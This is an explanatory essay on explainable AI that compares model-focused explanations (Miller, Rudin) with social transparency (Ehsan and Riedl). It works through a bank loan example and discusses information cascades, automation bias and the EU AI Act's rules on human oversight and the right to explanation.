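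A contrastive answer can also be short. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), also by Miller, uses the example of telling a magpie from a similar bird. The answer only needs to mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan, because both birds have beaks, feathers, wings and feet. Someone who knows how two cases differ can answer a contrastive question without knowing all the causes of either.

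Miller calls explanations selective because people pick one or two causes out of many, often the unusual ones. He calls them social because an explanation is part of a conversation and depends on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a way to build this social quality into systems that make plans. The method, called model reconciliation, compares the system's model of the task with what the person seems to believe about it, then looks for the least information she would need to make sense of the plan. Suppose a delivery robot takes a long route through a hospital because a corridor is closed. If the nurse waiting for it thinks the corridor is open, the robot only needs to tell her that it is closed.

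None of this requires leaving out the model. The program may have used the bird's white colouring to classify it. Miller's account is about which facts to give and how to present them, while Rudin's is about whether those facts are true of the model, so a designer can try to satisfy both.

A designer who accepts Miller's account still has to choose which comparison to use. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) distinguishes comparisons with another person, with one's own past, and with a hypothetical alternative. For the café owner, these might be "the baker has less debt", "your debts were lower two years ago" and "with €4,000 less debt, the model would have recommended approval". Only the hypothetical comparison gives her a target. The comparison with the baker also reveals a neighbour's finances to her.

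### Describing other people's decisions

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl use "social" in a broader sense. In *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), they call for explanation research that considers the people who use a system and the settings they work in. This work led to a proposal called social transparency, which means showing who used the AI's advice before, what they did with it, when and why. They point out in *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) that a company can add this information without changing the model, even if nobody can see inside it.

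Ehsan and colleagues introduced the idea in *Expanding Explainability* (2021), a study based on interviews with 29 people who used or built AI systems. The interviews centred on an invented sales scenario. The interviewee had to decide what price to quote a client for a software product, and an AI recommended a price and gave technical reasons for it. The interviewee then also saw how colleagues had dealt with earlier recommendations:

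- **Who:** the colleague and their role, which helps the salesperson judge how much weight their decision deserves.
- **What:** whether the colleague accepted the AI's price or did something else.
- **When:** the date, because a decision from before a change in the market may no longer be a good guide.
- **Why:** the colleague's reason, which may be something the model has no data about.

Ehsan and colleagues describe effects at three levels. At the technical level, interviewees could judge the AI by what had happened to its earlier recommendations as well as by its stated reasons. At the decision level, they learned about circumstances missing from the model, which gave them grounds to depart from the price it recommended. At the organisational level, they could see how colleagues handled such cases and whom to ask.

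The main argument for describing the social setting is that many decisions depend on facts the model never received. Even a perfect account of the model can show only which inputs it used, not what has happened to a client since someone entered the data. Liao and colleagues' question bank has a similar gap, because its nine types of question cover the model, its data and its output, but not what other users did with the advice.

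### One loan, explained both ways

Suppose the bank uses a points table of the kind Rudin favours, and it recommends refusing the café owner's loan. The loan officer could see either of these explanations, whose details are invented:

| | Explanation of the model | Explanation of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer sees | Debts above a third of income: −3. Missed payment in the past two years: −2. Steady income for three years: +2. The total is −3, and approval needs at least −1. | Maria, senior loan officer, 4 March: approved a loan for a bakery in the same street against the model's advice, because roadworks had closed the street in October and the bakery missed a payment that month. Tom, loan officer, 18 March: followed the model's advice and refused a restaurant. No reason given. |
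| What she can check | Whether the debts and the missed payment are correct | Whether the café also missed its payment in October |
| What she doesn't learn | That roadworks closed the street | How much the missed payment affected the result |

With only the points table, she confirms that the café owner missed a payment and refuses the loan. With only the notes, she finds that the payment was due in October and may approve the loan, but she doesn't know whether the debts alone would rule it out. With both, she sees that ignoring the missed payment raises the total from −3 to −1, which is just enough for approval.

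Rudin argues that a judge who knows something relevant about a defendant can't sensibly adjust a secret score, because she doesn't know whether the score already takes it into account. If it does, adjusting the score would count the same fact twice. So people who learn something from the setting may need to understand the model before they can use what they learned.

The notes could also mislead. If the café missed its payment in June, the roadworks are irrelevant, but a hurried officer may remember only that Maria approved a similar loan. Tom gave no reason in his entry, so the officer has nothing to check but could still treat it as a vote for refusal.

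### When colleagues are wrong

The interviews are weak evidence that social transparency improves decisions. Interviewees reacted to an imaginary sale, so nobody could observe whether their price was good. The interviews show what people think they would do with the information, but people in earlier experiments were poor judges of whether assistance had helped them.

The closest measured evidence in this literature is Lu and colleagues' experiment, in which second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. However, participants didn't see the reasons for those opinions, and the reason is the most useful part of Maria's note. A fair test of social transparency would compare the same record with and without reasons, on decisions with known answers.

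Records of decisions can also spread mistakes. Suppose each loan officer, on her own, judges a case correctly 70% of the time, and she can see earlier decisions on similar cases but not the reasons for them. If the first two officers approve, a third who leans towards refusal may reasonably conclude that their opinions outweigh hers. She approves as well, and so does everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade. Approvals after the first two lengthen the record but add no new information.

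The chance that the first two officers are both right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The chance that they are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The officers therefore settle on the wrong answer with a probability of:

*0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%*

If 11 officers judged the case separately and took a vote, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Showing the officers each other's decisions doubles the risk of error, even though each officer behaves sensibly.

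Seeing the reasons for earlier decisions can interrupt a cascade. If both earlier officers mention the same roadworks in their notes, a third can recognise that they relied on one piece of evidence. She could also record her own view before opening the notes, as in a decide-first design, although evidence is mixed on whether deciding first protects people from bad advice.

A loan record also can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, even if it includes reasons. The bank eventually learns whether Maria was right to overrule the model and lend, but not whether Tom was right to follow the model and refuse the restaurant. The record can therefore accumulate failures by people who overruled a refusal without showing which refusals were mistaken. Officers who learn from it may become too willing to agree with the model.

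People may also behave differently when they know others will read their decisions. A junior officer might avoid contradicting a director whose name appears above hers, or write a safe reason instead of the real one. Managers could use the record to monitor staff. Interviewees in Ehsan and colleagues' study raised concerns about privacy, bias, information overload and what would motivate people to write the notes. Removing names would protect staff but make it harder to tell an experienced colleague's judgement from a beginner's.

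### Readers with and without AI training

The same explanation can have different effects on different readers. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl report that people familiar with the technical side of computing perceived explanations differently from people who weren't, most clearly in how understandable the explanations seemed and how much confidence they inspired. This observation came from qualitative analysis of a case study, and they propose testing it by giving the same explanation to related groups, such as the engineers and passengers of self-driving cars.

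In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan and colleagues later compared people who had a background in AI with people who didn't. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, but for different reasons. People with an AI background tended to think they could use the numbers to diagnose the system, even when the meaning was unclear. People without one sometimes took numbers they couldn't understand as a sign that the system was intelligent.

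This is a problem for anyone who thinks an accurate description of the model is enough. Developers who write these descriptions have AI training, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a loan officer will read "−3". It isn't evidence for social explanations either, since a note from a colleague may also mean different things to a new employee and an experienced one. The study measured how people perceived explanations, not whether they made better decisions with them.

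### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to the dispute. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, and Article 86 concerns the people affected by its use. Annex III of the Act lists many high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those used for emergency triage.

**Article 14.** Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

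- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it operates;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 14 doesn't require an inherently interpretable model or an explanation of every output. It doesn't mention colleagues' decisions either, though a record of them might help someone understand the system's limitations.

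The AI Act's requirement to keep people aware of automation bias is unusual in a law and may achieve little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that placing this duty on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. For example, a bank that gives its officers 30 seconds per application can undo whatever the provider built in. The paper also questions whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly or only require awareness of it.

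The experimental evidence on awareness is mixed. Warnings about errors seemed to help in Vicente and Matute's later experiments but did little for the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

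Under Article 86, the café owner would have a right to an explanation from the bank, not from the company that built the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. She could ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

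The AI's role is a fact about the social setting. The bank might have to tell the applicant whether the officer saw the recommendation before forming a view, and whether the officer could overrule it. The main elements of the decision are the reasons for it, which may differ from the factors behind the model's recommendation. If the officer refused the loan because of something in the café's business plan, even a perfect description of the model wouldn't explain the refusal. But if the officer simply accepted the recommendation, the bank can't give the main elements truthfully unless it knows which factors the recommendation was based on.

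A manual from Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), notes that people often need an explanation of a decision before they can claim compensation or go to court. However, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides an equivalent right.

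In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It added that a complex formula would not be enough, but that an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling combines Rudin's demand for accuracy with Miller's point about contrast.

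### When the articles apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 was due to apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards were delayed and national authorities were slow to prepare.

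It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus doesn't list it among the postponed provisions, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. The café owner could argue that she already has the right, and the bank could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk for this purpose. On the wording alone, the bank's argument looks stronger.

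Many existing systems may remain exempt from both articles for longer. The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore keep using an old, unchanged loan model without meeting these requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

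The Omnibus also weakened a related duty, under which providers and organisations that use AI had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that they now have to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training affects how people read an explanation, so a provider can't assume that an officer will understand one just because the law requires her employer to support her training.

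### Choosing by purpose

Which explanation people need depends largely on what they want to do with it.

Developers debugging a model need an accurate account of it, because they have to find and change whatever causes an error. Records of human decisions can help them find the cause. For example, if officers repeatedly overrule the model's refusals for businesses on one street, the model may lack information about roadworks there.

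To contest the decision, the café owner needs to know which facts counted against her, whether they are correct and what would have changed the result. An unfaithful explanation could lead her to spend months disputing a missed payment that didn't affect the decision. She also needs to know who made the decision and who can change it, but Maria's opinion of the bakery would not help her.

When deciding, the officer needs information that she can check in the time available and that might change her answer. This could be a surprising input, a fact the model lacks, or the kind of evidence evaluative AI provides. Experiments don't yet support a general preference for either model or social explanations for this purpose.

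An auditor who wants to know why the bank refused a loan last year needs the record that social transparency provides of who did what, when and why. She also needs the model version and the output the officer saw. If the bank has since updated the model, a description of the current one may not explain the old decision.

A bank can therefore usually provide the two kinds of explanation to different people. They conflict when the officer has too little time to attend to both. If she has half a minute for an application, each colleague's note she reads leaves less time to check the model's inputs, and a combined display may lead her to skim both.

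Choosing which reasons to include is another source of conflict. One relevant reason may help an officer more than 20 accurate ones, but an applicant who wants to contest the decision may need a reason that the bank left out. The bank could mention her debts, which she can't dispute, and omit a questionable rule about her neighbourhood. It could reduce this risk by giving a short answer first and the full record on request, as long as the record is accurate.

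The deepest disagreement is over whether to use a black box at all. Ehsan and Riedl see social transparency's ability to work with opaque models as an advantage. In Rudin's view, a bank should replace such a model rather than make it more acceptable by adding colleagues' notes. Her objection is strongest where an interpretable model performs equally well, because a bank that keeps the black box then gives up the ability to inspect its decisions without gaining accuracy. Where no such model exists, the bank has to choose between an opaque system and less accurate decisions. If it chooses the opaque system, records of how people used it may be among the few ways to find out where it fails.
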